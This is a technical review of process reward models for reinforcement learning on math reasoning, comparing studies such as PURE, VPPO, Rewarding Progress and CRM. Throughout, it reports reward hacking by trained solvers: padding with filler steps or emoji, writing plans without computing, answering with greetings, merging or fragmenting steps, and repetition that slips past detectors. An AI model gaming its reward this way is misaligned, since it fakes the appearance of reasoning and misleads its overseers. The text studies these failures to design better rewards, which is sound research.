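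The July 2026 experiment by Palandye and colleagues is the most recent of these comparisons and the only one that varied the balance between steps and answer. Its accuracy figures seemed to favour step-heavy rewards, but each figure comes from a single training run of 580 updates, with five solutions per problem in each comparison group. With 1,319 test questions, chance in the choice of questions can't explain a ten-point gap, but nobody knows how much the result would change if the researchers repeated the training. Repeating it might also change the dip below answer-only training at weights of 0.1 and 0.9, which they interpret as a conflict between the two rewards.

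All the trained models scored much higher than the untrained one, which scored 33.1 percent. The researchers say the untrained model answered directly, without written reasoning, so part of every gain may come simply from writing out the steps.

The evidence on reasoning is more troubling for step rewards. The abstract credits step-only training with more valid steps and with solutions closer to the reference length. The paper's own measurements on 45 questions point the other way:

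| Training | Difference from reference length (steps) | Share of steps that matched the reference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 0.79 |
| Steps only | 6.49 | 0.64 |
| Answer only | 3.64 | 0.77 |
| Steps 0.9, answer 0.1 | 3.49 | 0.84 |

The step-only model had the lowest share of matching steps of the four models, even though it was rewarded for almost exactly that. This may be partly due to chance, because there were so few questions.

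The reward may explain the extra length. It was the share of steps that matched, so a model with three correct steps out of four scored 0.75. Repeating two of the correct steps would give it five out of six, or 0.83, if the grader counted the same calculation twice, which the paper doesn't specify. A penalty for long solutions began only at one and a half times the reference length. Averaging the step scores therefore limits the gain from repetition but doesn't by itself prevent it.

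### Does outcome feedback need more data?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain assumptions, training on results alone does not need vastly more examples than training on step feedback, even though step feedback contains more information than a single result.

They consider a fixed set of n recorded attempts, each with H steps. Every step has a true reward. With process supervision the learner sees all of these rewards, and with outcome supervision it sees only their sum. The learner can still estimate the individual rewards by looking for values whose sums fit the recorded totals as closely as possible. For any new policy, the resulting error in its estimated return is, up to a constant factor, at most:

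H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ)/n)

Here |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. C measures how well the recorded attempts cover the new policy. It is the largest factor by which any combination of state and action is more common under the new policy than in the records.

The improvement comes from C. Suppose an attempt consists of ten choices between two options, and the state is just the number of choices made so far. The records contain each option half the time, and the new policy always takes the first. Each choice it makes is then twice as common as in the records, so C is 2, but the complete sequence of ten first options is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as common. Earlier analyses suggested that outcome supervision depends on the larger number, which grows exponentially with length. Jia and colleagues show that the smaller one is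 enough. The number of attempts needed still grows polynomially with length, and under this bound, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many attempts for the same accuracy.

For language models, much of this advantage disappears. The state of a language model is everything it has written so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. By the tenth choice the state contains the whole attempt, and C is 1,024 as well. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for models that write token by token when they discuss a related training method.

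The theorem also assumes that the result equals the sum of the true step rewards. The face-mask solution breaks that assumption if the designer wants sound reasoning. Its true step rewards should then add up to less than those of a sound solution, but the answer check gives both the same mark, so no amount of data from answer checks would reveal the difference. The theorem therefore concerns how efficiently a learner can pursue a goal that the results measure correctly, which is not the case when a solution takes a shortcut.

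Within those limits, Jia and colleagues suggest that any observed advantage of step feedback probably comes from the training methods, not from a basic shortage of information in final-answer feedback. Math-Shepherd's results fit this view, since the labels for both its steps and its outcome reward model came entirely from checks of final answers.

Using such labels directly as rewards has a flaw. A soft label estimates what reinforcement learning calls a Q-value, here the chance that the completer succeeds after a given step. Jia and colleagues prove that a policy that maximises the sum of Q-values can be far from the best one. In a made-up example, a problem has two methods, each two steps long. After the first step of method A, the completer succeeds only 20 percent of the time, but the right second step makes success certain. Method B gives a 70 percent chance after each step. The Q-values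 add up to 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 for A and 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 for B, so the learner prefers B, even though B fails three times in ten and A can succeed every time.

The remedy is to reward each step for the change it makes in the chance of success, known as the advantage. If the completer's chance before the first step was 0.45, A earns −0.25 + 0.8 = 0.55 and B earns 0.25 + 0 = 0.25, so the better method again earns more. Each total is the method's real chance of success minus the initial 0.45, because the intermediate chances cancel. In a written solution, where each step leads to one definite next state, these rewards amount to the final reward plus a potential-based bonus, so they can't make a learner give up a shortcut that the answer check rewards.

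## Language models trained to maximize the sum of step scores

The simplest way to train a solver with a PRM is to treat the score for each step as a reward and maximise the sum, S. This sum then depends on how many steps a solution has, which the solver controls.

A made-up example shows what can go wrong. Solution A contains one bad step, while solution B consists of three mediocre but acceptable ones.

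| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| A with two padding steps | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.2 |

The sum ranks A above B because A's two good steps make up for its bad one. Two easy padding steps add another 1.8 points without correcting anything. The minimum step score, which some researchers already use to rank finished solutions, puts B first, and padding doesn't change it.

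### Collapse after 25 updates

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained three language models on step scores: Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which specialise in mathematics. They trained the models on about 8,000 of the harder problems in MATH. Each model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and training compared these solutions with one another.

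Cheng and colleagues trained the grader on PRM800K, OpenAI's human-labelled dataset. It scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, where the previous best was 56.5. In an example from the paper, its step scores range from −0.70 to 0.99. When the researchers rewarded a correct final answer, they gave it 1 point. A correct solution with nine steps that each scored close to 1 would therefore have S near 9 and B = 1, which easily satisfies the size rule.

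Training on the sum collapsed at update 25, both with step scores alone and with an added reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems. By update 80, the solver's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 percent before training to around 30 percent. The group calls its method PURE. In its training records, *Logs of PURE*, the step total had risen by update 300, while the share of correct answers had fallen to almost zero.

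The solver had learned to write plans without carrying them out. When asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, one model wrote seven steps with headings, such as rewriting the terms with identities and combining the constants, but never calculated anything. Its last step was to add the results and obtain the final value, but the model never gave one.

Another example from training shows how the sum encourages this. The problem is to find where a complex number ends up after a rotation. The solver wrote three steps of planning, which scored 2.71 in total, and six steps of working, which totaled −0.17. Its total score would have been higher if it had stopped after the plan. Under summation, each step's credit is its own score plus all later scores, so the first working step had a credit of −0.17 even though it scored 0.90. All three planning steps had positive credit and all six working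 steps had negative credit, so training made the plan more likely and the working less likely.

Cheng and colleagues describe the low-scoring steps as incorrect, but the calculation as printed appears to be right, since the rotation does take the number to 6 − 5i, the solver's answer. If so, the grader penalised correct steps, and the problem comes partly from a low g as well as from summing the scores.

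### Judging a solution by its weakest step

PURE replaces the sum with a minimum. Each step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score as credit, and later steps get 0. With scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the first two steps get 0.2 each and the third gets 0. A solution can't earn more by being longer, because its minimum can't exceed the highest score the grader gives to a single step.

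In practice the method approximates the minimum. It multiplies each score r by a weight and adds up the results:

weight = exp(−r/T) / (sum of exp(−r/T) over all steps)

Low scores get large weights, and a smaller T brings the total closer to the lowest step score. Cheng and colleagues used T = 0.1, the best of the three settings they tried. With that value, solution A's total is 0.201, and two padding steps raise it only to 0.203, far below B's 0.6. With T = 1, A's total would be 0.55 without padding and 0.67 with it, so padding would again lift the flawed solution above B.

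The next table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks, in percent.

| Base model | Before training | Step scores (minimum) | Correct answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Training on step scores alone worked about as well as training on verifiable rewards, and it didn't require known answers. On MATH problems, the solvers trained with step scores also took about 30 percent as many updates to reach the same accuracy.

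The combined runs used known answers for a tenth of the training problems, about 800 of the 8,000. The other 7,200 had step scores only. (The tenth is a share of the problems and has nothing to do with how much weight the answer carried.)

The best model's 53.3 percent average depends heavily on one benchmark. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, it scored 82.5 percent, while the models trained on step scores alone or answers alone both scored 60 percent, a difference of nine problems. On the other four benchmarks, the three models averaged about 46.0, 45.4 and 45.3 percent. Cheng and colleagues also report the best saved version from each run, which makes a lucky result more likely. The combination also beat the next best method by 2 to 3 points with the other two base models, so its advantage is probably real but smaller than the 53.3 percent suggests.

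### Greetings, giant steps and repetition

Using the minimum step score delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. In the run shown in the paper, the solver trained on step scores alone began to fail at update 270, and Cheng and colleagues saw the same problem in all their experiments of this kind. The solver stopped attempting the math problems and wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The PRM gave these responses high scores because it scores each step using only the text so far, regardless of whether a solution follows. Taking the minimum didn't help because the responses contained no low-scoring step.

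Scoring a solution by its lowest step score conflicts with the original proposal, under which a learner loses points for any steps it skips. With the minimum, one well-scored step gets as many points as ten equally good ones, so the learner loses nothing by skipping the other nine.

In the earlier example, B = 10, the shortcut succeeds nine times in ten, and honest work succeeds half the time. If the step component is worth 15 times the lowest step score and the grader gives every honest step 0.9, honest work averages 13.5 + 5 = 18.5 points. If the grader also gives 0.9 to a single line stating the answer, the shortcut averages 13.5 + 9 = 22.5 points and regains its full lead of 4. Using the lowest score can therefore discourage a shortcut that contains a visibly bad step, but not one that leaves steps out.

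Another failure arose in a version of training that subtracted the other solutions' average reward per step from every step. This favored solutions with fewer steps. Suppose two solutions are each worth 0.6 and the average per step is 0.1. A solution with three steps keeps 0.3, while one with nine steps gets −0.3. Because a blank line marked the end of each step, the solver learned to leave out blank lines and write everything as one enormous step, which received only one score from the PRM. In one such response, it gave the length of a line in a triangle as √545, or about 23.3, when the correct answer is 30. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by subtracting an average based on tokens instead of steps.

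Even a check on the final answer can accept bad responses. In a run that combined doubled step scores with a reward for the final answer, the step component could reach about 2 points, against 1 for a correct answer. Training was stable for 360 updates. At update 361, the solver began to produce long, highly repetitive responses that the answer check accepted, and by update 365 training had collapsed. Cheng and colleagues tried withholding the reward whenever a program detected repetition, but this helped little because the solver learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms that the program missed. The penalty for loops in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* could fail similarly because it relies on the PRM itself to flag them.

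### Summation with known answers for every problem

Cheng and colleagues call summation the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, repeats the claim. But *Logs of PURE* includes a run in which training on the sum was stable too, when the researchers supplied known answers for all 8,000 problems instead of 800. That model averaged 51.2 percent, compared with 50.9 percent for the model trained on the minimum with the same answers.

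Summing the step scores did harm where the final reward was missing. The collapsed runs had no reward for a correct answer on at least nine problems in ten. On those problems B was zero, as in the boat race, so a solver that planned without finishing lost only the scores for its working.

This is one of the more favourable results for the size rule in language models. S could be several times B, training was stable, and the model did better than one trained on answers alone, at 48.3 percent. But this is a single run, and averages on these benchmarks can easily shift by a few points. The benchmarks also score only final answers, so they don't measure whether the large step total deterred any shortcuts.

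### Filler that still earned points

In an earlier experiment, rewarding correct answers to every problem was not enough. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct to solve MATH problems. A correct answer earned 5 points, and each step earned its process reward model (PRM) score, up to 1 point. Six steps scored at 0.9 each therefore earned 5.4 points, more than a correct answer.

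The solver learned to write many tiny steps. When given the first six terms of a sequence and asked for the tenth, it began with "Understand pattern." (0.98), "Find known numbers." (0.97) and "Establish formula." (0.96). Later steps were single words or emoji. A step that read "Step nothing." scored 0.13. The whole response earned 146.42 points, about 29 times the reward for a correct answer.

The PRM gave the worst filler low scores, but these were still above zero and so added to the total. In PURE, steps graded as wrong had negative scores, which reduced the total. That may be why training on the sum did not fail in PURE once every problem had a known answer, although the two studies also used different solvers, graders and training methods.

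Gao and colleagues tested two repairs. The one they call Clip chooses a threshold η (eta) and pays:

step reward = min(score − η, 0)

With η = 0.5, the steps in solution A from the earlier example earn 0, 0 and −0.3, while solution B neither gains nor loses points. Padding steps originally scored at 0.9 also earn 0. The solver can now only lose points through its steps, so it has no reason to add extra steps.

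The other repair, Delta, gives each step a reward equal to its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing because the answer reward already covers it. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. Their rewards are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0, which add up to 0.9, the first step's score. The rewards from the second step onwards add up to 0.8, the second step's score. Each step is therefore credited for its own quality, not for the scores of later steps, and the total can't exceed 1 however long the solution is.

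The table shows accuracy on the MATH test set when the solver always chose its most likely next token.

| Reward in training | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9 |
| Correct answer | 30.6 |
| Correct answer and ORM score | 30.6 |
| Correct answer and summed step scores | 11.2 |
| Correct answer and Clip | 30.3 |
| Correct answer and Delta | 30.7 |
| Correct answer, Clip and Delta | 31.4 |

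The 11.2 percent figure comes from the end of the first pass through the training data, because performance degraded in later passes. Clip and Delta prevented the damage but added little to the answer reward. Across six models, using both changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points compared with rewarding only correct answers.

Both repairs also drop the size rule. With Clip, the step total is never above zero, and with Delta, it is at most a fifth of the reward for a correct answer.

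Simpler limits on length did not work reliably. Gao and colleagues took a real solution, inserted nonsense or repeated text, and compared the returns under different schemes. Nonsense steps still increased the return when a fixed penalty was subtracted for each step. Dividing the total by the number of steps failed when they repeated the closing sentence enough times.

### Why DeepSeek avoided learned graders

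The Chinese company DeepSeek did not use PRMs in the reasoning training for its R1 models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO and two simple rewards, one for a correct answer, which a program could check, and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

The researchers give two reasons for not using a trained reward model. They had observed that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the reward model to keep up would take a lot of computing power and complicate the process. Both reasons apply to ORMs as well as PRMs, so they are objections to learned graders in general rather than to rewarding steps.

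DeepSeek used learned graders for helpfulness and safety, where no program can check the answer. But it used them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on preference scores could lead to reward hacking.

Replacing the learned grader with rules doesn't guarantee success either. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying step rewards from a language-model judge, from rules that matched intermediate values, and from measures of the model's uncertainty. None gave a useful training signal for any of three model sizes on two datasets. The plausible rewards each suited only one kind of task, such as linear algebra or logical inference.

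### Paying only for the part before the first error

Benchmarks such as ProcessBench usually test whether a PRM can find the first wrong step, while training often depends on the exact score of every step. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore used the PRM only to locate the first error, a method they call Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO).

The idea is to keep what is useful in failed attempts. In a sample of 3,000 wrong solutions, 88 percent had at least one correct step before the first error, and the correct opening made up 34 percent of the steps on average. Liu and colleagues also tested the model on AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems. On eight of them, the model failed in all 32 attempts but reached the correct answer at least once when it continued from one of its own correct openings. This comparison favours the openings, because the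 model made 32 new attempts from each of up to 32 openings per problem, which could add up to over a thousand. It might also have solved some of these problems with that many attempts from scratch.

In VPPO, every token of a correct solution gets a credit of 1. In a wrong solution, the tokens in the rewarded opening get 0.5 and the rest get 0. Training then subtracts the average credit of the solutions in the group.

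Suppose the group has one correct solution and one wrong solution whose first half is sound. Their average credits are 1 and 0.25, so the group average is 0.625. Subtracting that average leaves the correct solution at +0.375, the sound half at −0.125 and the faulty half at −0.625. Rewarding only the answer would put both halves of the wrong solution at −0.5. For Qwen3-4B, which was already trained to follow instructions, the researchers also raised any negative value for a sound opening to zero.

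The method can learn from problems the model never solves. If both solutions are wrong and each has a sound first half, the group average is 0.25. The sound halves get +0.25 and the faulty halves −0.25, while a reward for answers alone would treat all the text the same. In a simplified setting where a hard problem needs H correct steps, Liu and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows roughly like 2ᴴ/H for answer-only training and is at most about H for VPPO. This is roughly because answer-only training has to find the whole solution by chance, while VPPO can learn it one step at a time.

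The first version had a loophole because the solver marked its own steps, writing "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. A long step that ended in an error earned no credit, but if the solver split it into many short steps, it could earn credit for everything before the error. The solver learned to do this, and its solutions became long and fragmented. Liu and colleagues responded by withholding credit from the end of each correct opening, over a stretch as long as the question. This greatly reduced the number of steps, although they acknowledge that the method still depends on the solver's own labels and that the best length to withhold may differ in other settings.

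The next table gives average accuracy, in percent, on eight mathematics benchmarks. The reward in the mixed scheme combined the average PRM score with the correctness of the answer.

| Model | Answer only | Mixed | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

VPPO scored 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than answer-only training, while the mixed scheme scored lower every time. VPPO also made the models more likely to solve a problem at least once in 128 attempts. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this rate rose from 53.3 to 59.9 percent on two AIME sets.

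In VPPO, a wrong solution gets at most half the credit of a correct one, so step rewards can never outweigh the reward for a correct answer. Liu and colleagues found that performance was stable as long as this fraction was not too large. The method isn't meant to catch shortcuts, because a correct answer gets full credit regardless of its steps.

### Size, addition and false credit

A wrong solution can rank above a right one if its step total is large enough. In the scheme of Gao and colleagues, six steps at 0.9 followed by a wrong answer earn 5.4 points, more than the 5 for a correct answer with no steps. But a large step total doesn't seem to destabilize training by itself. The PURE run that summed step scores and used 8,000 known answers stayed stable, and so did the small model that Palandye and colleagues trained with 0.9 of the weight on its steps.

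Models pad their responses because the step scores are added together. Even a perfect grader would reward padding, since a needless step can still be correct. Shrinking the step rewards would only partly help. At a hundredth of their weight, the steps in the 146-point response would have earned less than 1.5 points, well below the reward for a correct answer, but a model that already had the answer could still gain a little by adding steps. Adding the scores also means that planning steps can get credit for a long run of high scores that come later.

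The solver produced the greetings and the emoji because the grader wrongly gave them credit. Capping the total score stops the solver from accumulating such credit, but a greeting can still score as high as a full solution. Preventing that requires a better grader or a reward for the correct answer. In PURE, known answers for a tenth of the problems were enough to keep the solver working on the problems.

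The single giant step and the fragmented solutions also arose because the solver controlled where each step began and ended. A Minecraft agent lacks this control because the game determines what counts as a milestone, so a large step total is much safer there.

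## Step rewards that depend on the final answer

The solvers that wrote filler and greetings could earn step rewards whether or not a correct answer followed. Several research groups have kept step scores but made their value depend on the answer, so that good-looking steps can't outweigh a wrong result. The size rule, which rewards the steps more than the answer, does nearly the opposite.

### Only differences within a group count

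Many of these methods compare several solutions to the same problem, as GRPO does. Step rewards then matter only to the extent that their totals differ between solutions. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and two of four solutions are correct. If all four also earn 10 points for their steps, their scores are 11, 11, 10 and 10. Subtracting the average leaves +0.5 for the correct solutions and −0.5 for the wrong ones, the same as with no step rewards, so the final reward decides the comparison even though S is ten times B.

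Real step scores are never that even. Suppose grading errors add normally distributed noise to each step total, with a standard deviation of a tenth of S. The table compares a correct and a wrong solution whose step totals would be equal without these errors.

| Step total | Chance that the wrong solution scores higher (percent) |
|---|---|
| S = B | Practically 0 |
| S = 5B | 8 |
| S = 10B | 24 |
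| S = 20B | 36 |

As S grows, the ranking becomes closer to random. GRPO divides by the group's spread, but this doesn't help because it shrinks the reward for the answer along with the noise.

### Centring the scores of wrong solutions

Step scores can also be biased. PRMs often give high scores to a fluent solution that ends in a wrong answer. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, correct for this by taking the average process score of the wrong solutions in a group and subtracting it from each of them. Correct solutions keep their full score. The training signal for a solution is then:

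signal = A + λP

A is the usual group comparison based on answers, P is the process score after this correction, and λ (lambda) is the weight on process scores. The paper doesn't report the value of λ.

In one of its examples, the solver had to find the largest possible value of (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. It assumed that all four numbers were equal and got 3/4, but the correct answer is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The solution still received a process score of 0.736 for its tidy steps. The wrong solutions in its group averaged 0.643, so centring reduced its score to 0.093.

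In the next table, this solution is number 3 in a group of four. The other scores and the weight λ = 2 are invented.

| Solution | Answer | Process score | A | Signal without centring | Signal with centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0.80 | +1 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| 2 | Correct | 0.60 | +1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 3 | Wrong | 0.736 | −1 | 0.47 | −0.81 |
| 4 | Wrong | 0.55 | −1 | 0.10 | −1.19 |

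Without centring, both wrong solutions have a positive signal, so training reinforces them. Centring makes training discourage both, though it discourages the more fluent one slightly less. In preliminary experiments, Rezaei Ravari and colleagues got worse results when they centred the correct solutions too. They attribute this to a smaller gap between correct and wrong solutions.

They also argue that centring leaves the average direction of training unchanged and only reduces noise. That would be true if they subtracted the same amount from every solution, but they subtract it only from wrong ones, which penalises wrong answers and changes the direction.

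When every solution in a group is wrong, A is zero and only the centred scores remain. In the example, solution 3 would then get +0.19 and solution 4 −0.19. Training therefore still favours the most fluent wrong solution on problems the model never solves. This may be useful if that solution is closer to being right, but nothing checks the PRM's scores on these problems.

The process score is an average, so extra steps don't add to it. The method averages the step scores in windows of three and lowers a window's average when its scores differ. A window with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 averages 0.7 but counts as 0.47, while a window with three scores of 0.7 counts as 0.7.

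Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest MATH problems, using a fixed 7-billion-parameter PRM. The table gives accuracy on 500 MATH test problems, averaged over ten runs.

| Training | Solutions per problem | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 8 | 68.4 |
| Answers only | 16 | 69.7 |
| Full method | 8 | 74.9 |
| Without the penalty for uneven scores | 8 | 71.8 |
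| Without centring | 8 | 67.8 |

Without centring, the step scores made results slightly worse overall. In another comparison, with four solutions per problem, subtracting the whole group's average from every process score gave 63.8 percent, against 74.1 percent for the full method. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the differences between solutions, so fluent wrong solutions keep their advantage.

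With a 7-billion-parameter solver, the full method scored higher than the best answer-only result on three of six benchmarks and lower on the other three. On AMC23, it scored 57 percent, compared with 66 percent for the best answer-only result. The comparisons leave out the compute used to run the PRM, which can add substantially to the total needed for training.

### Paying for progress

In another design, each step earns the change it makes in the chance of a correct answer, the reward that Jia and colleagues recommend over the chance itself. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, estimate this chance using a separate language model, the "prover", which tries to finish the solution from each point. The difference between its success rates before and after a step is the step's progress. The training signal for a step is:

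signal = Q + α × progress

Q is the solver's own chance of reaching a correct answer after the step. The weight α (alpha) was 5 for a solver with 2 billion parameters and 3 for one with 9 billion. Most values of α between 0.5 and 6 gave better results than rewarding only the final answer.

The next table follows an invented solution to a problem that the prover solves 40 percent of the time from the start.

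| Step | Prover's chance afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0.40 | 0 |
| Sets up the right equation | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| Makes an arithmetic mistake | 0.10 | −0.60 |
| Finds and corrects the mistake | 0.80 | +0.70 |
| Gives the correct answer | 1.00 | +0.20 |

The intermediate chances cancel, as in the example from Jia and colleagues, so the step rewards total 0.60 for every correct solution to this problem and −0.40 for every wrong one. With α = 5, these totals become 3 points and −2 points, while the correct answer itself earns 1 point. S is therefore three times B, as the size rule requires, but the solver can't earn the 3 points without the correct answer.

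Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress, so the right equation gets its +0.30 even if the solution later fails. This lets the solver learn from good steps in wrong solutions.

They also tried rewarding the prover's chance of success instead of the change in it. The restatement in the table would then earn 0.40 even though it made no progress. The solver learned to begin its answers with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and got stuck there across several training runs. Asked how many ways there are to choose a committee of 4 from 25 people, it wrote this line and the right formula but answered 104,005 instead of 12,650.

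### Why the prover has to be a different model

If the solver acts as its own prover, rewarding progress adds no new information to training. Reinforcement learning already compares each step with the solver's average chance of success, so the update points in the same direction as one based on answers alone.

The prover's strength matters too. A very weak prover fails after almost any step, and a very strong one succeeds after almost any step, so in both cases nearly every step shows zero progress. For example, suppose a model succeeds 30 percent of the time after a good step and 10 percent of the time after a bad one. A prover that gets K tries, and counts as successful if any of them is correct, has this chance:

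1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ

With one try, the prover's success rate is 20 percentage points higher after the good step than after the bad one. With four tries, the rates are 76 and 34 percent, a gap of 42 points. With 32 tries, they are almost 100 and 97 percent, and the gap shrinks to 3 points.

Setlur and colleagues found the same pattern when they used progress to guide a search for solutions. For the 2-billion-parameter model, a prover with four tries worked better than one with two or 32. In a toy task where the solver had to produce a hidden sequence of five numbers, only provers of moderate strength helped. They also showed mathematically that a prover weaker than the solver can be useful if it distinguishes the solver's good steps from its bad ones and doesn't disagree too strongly with the solver about which steps are good.

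They then trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. Accuracy was more than 7 percent higher with progress rewards than with outcome rewards alone, and training needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both solvers, although both soon outperformed it.

Progress rewards also preserved more variety. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the small model trained on outcomes alone solved fewer problems than an earlier version without reinforcement learning. The model trained on progress could solve some problems that the earlier version had failed in 256 attempts.

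Progress rewards don't measure whether a step is mathematically sound. Setlur and colleagues defend this by arguing that a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find the answer. Their view is sensible if only the answer matters, but progress rewards don't assure a designer that the model's reasoning is sound.

### Rewards that add up to the chance of success

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build the link to the answer into the grader. Their Conditional Reward Model (CRM) estimates h, the chance that the current step is the one where the solution goes wrong, given that all the earlier steps were fine. The step reward is:

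step reward = log(1 − h)

A solution reaches a correct answer only if no step goes wrong, so its estimated chance of success is the product of its steps' (1 − h) values. Each step's reward is the natural logarithm of its (1 − h) value. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the step rewards add up to the logarithm of the chance of success. If the values for three steps are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the chance of success is 0.405. The step rewards are −0.105, −0.105 and −0.693, which add up to about −0.904, the natural logarithm of 0.405.

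No step reward can be positive, so padding can't increase the reward. A needless step that the grader rates 99 percent safe lowers it by about 0.01 points. The size rule can't hold, because S is never above zero.

Zhang and colleagues derive the reward from potential-based shaping and cite its guarantee that the best policy stays the same. That guarantee requires the potential to be the same at every ending, but CRM's final potential is the logarithm of the grader's estimated chance of success. It is about −0.1 when the estimate is 90 percent and −3 when it is 5 percent. The step rewards can therefore change which policy is best, and in runs without an answer check they are the whole objective.

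Step rewards can even outweigh a correct answer. In the combined version, a correct answer adds the verifiable reward to the last step's reward, but S can still fall without limit, though it cannot rise above a maximum. If the verifiable reward is 1 point, a correct solution that the grader rates at 20 percent totals 1 − 1.61 = −0.61, while a wrong solution rated at 95 percent totals −0.05. A correct solution rated below about 37 percent scores lower than a wrong one rated at 100 percent.

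Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, including those of PURE, which judges a solution by its weakest step. These averages come from their results on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Average accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9 |
| PURE | 42.2 |
| Answer check | 43.7 |
| CRM | 48.5 |
| PURE and answer check | 46.7 |
| CRM and answer check | 49.7 |

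The model trained with CRM did better than the one trained with the answer check on all six benchmarks, though CRM had also learned from known answers indirectly, through its Math-Shepherd training labels. Part of the lead comes from AIME 2024, a set of only 30 problems, of which the model trained with CRM solved 13 and the other solved 9. Without that set, the average lead falls from 4.9 to 3.2 points.

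Training with CRM stayed stable, but with the ordinary PRM, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell. One solver trained with the PRM started summing an arithmetic sequence and then wrote the same heading over and over.

Two further tests suggest that CRM's success depends on both its grader and the logarithm. Using the logarithm of an ordinary PRM's scores as the reward gave 71.4 percent on MATH problems, compared with 77.8 percent for CRM. Keeping CRM's grader but rewarding 1 − h directly also gave 71.4 percent. In both tests, the solver's responses became very short. This is easy to explain with the logarithm of PRM scores, because every extra step lowers the total reward, but it is surprising with 1 − h, because every extra step raises it.

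### Rewarding only new record highs

Step rewards can sometimes come from the solver itself, without a separate grader. In *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure the likelihood the solver assigns to the known answer after each step. Their reward, Marginal Information Gain (MIG), goes only to steps that raise this likelihood above its previous highest value.

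Suppose the answer is a single token whose probability starts at 0.05. Over four steps it changes to 0.20, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60. MIG uses logarithms, so the first step earns log(0.20/0.05) = 1.39. The second step earns nothing because it lowers the probability, and the third earns nothing because it only restores the earlier level. The fourth earns log(0.60/0.20) = 1.10. The total of 2.49 depends only on the starting probability and the highest one, so moving back and forth adds no reward, as in a game that rewards each sub-goal once. But a solution that reaches a high and then goes wrong keeps everything it earned, which it would not under progress rewards.

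The answer still has the most influence because it has a much larger weight. For each group of solutions, Wang and colleagues convert the step totals and the answer rewards separately to a common scale, then give the step part a weight of 0.01 and the answer part a weight of 1. Doubling every step reward would change almost nothing because the scaling cancels it out. However, the scaling also magnifies small differences. Step totals of 10.00, 10.00, 10.01 and 10.01 become roughly −1, −1, +1 and +1, even if the difference is pure noise, although the small weight limits the harm.

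A 3-billion-parameter model trained with rewards for answers and format averaged 63.9 percent accuracy on four text benchmarks. The average was 64.9 percent when MIG was added, and 63.0 percent when the model was trained on MIG and format alone. Each figure comes from a single run, so a difference of one point means little.

### Making every step total zero

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, guarantee that step scores can't change which policy is best. In the simpler of their two methods, they subtract the average step score of a solution from each of its steps:

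new step reward = step score − average step score in that solution

If four steps score 1, 1, −1 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the new rewards are 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 and 0.5. These add up to zero, as they do for any solution. Without discounting, the return of every complete solution therefore equals its final reward, so the step rewards can't change the ranking of policies.

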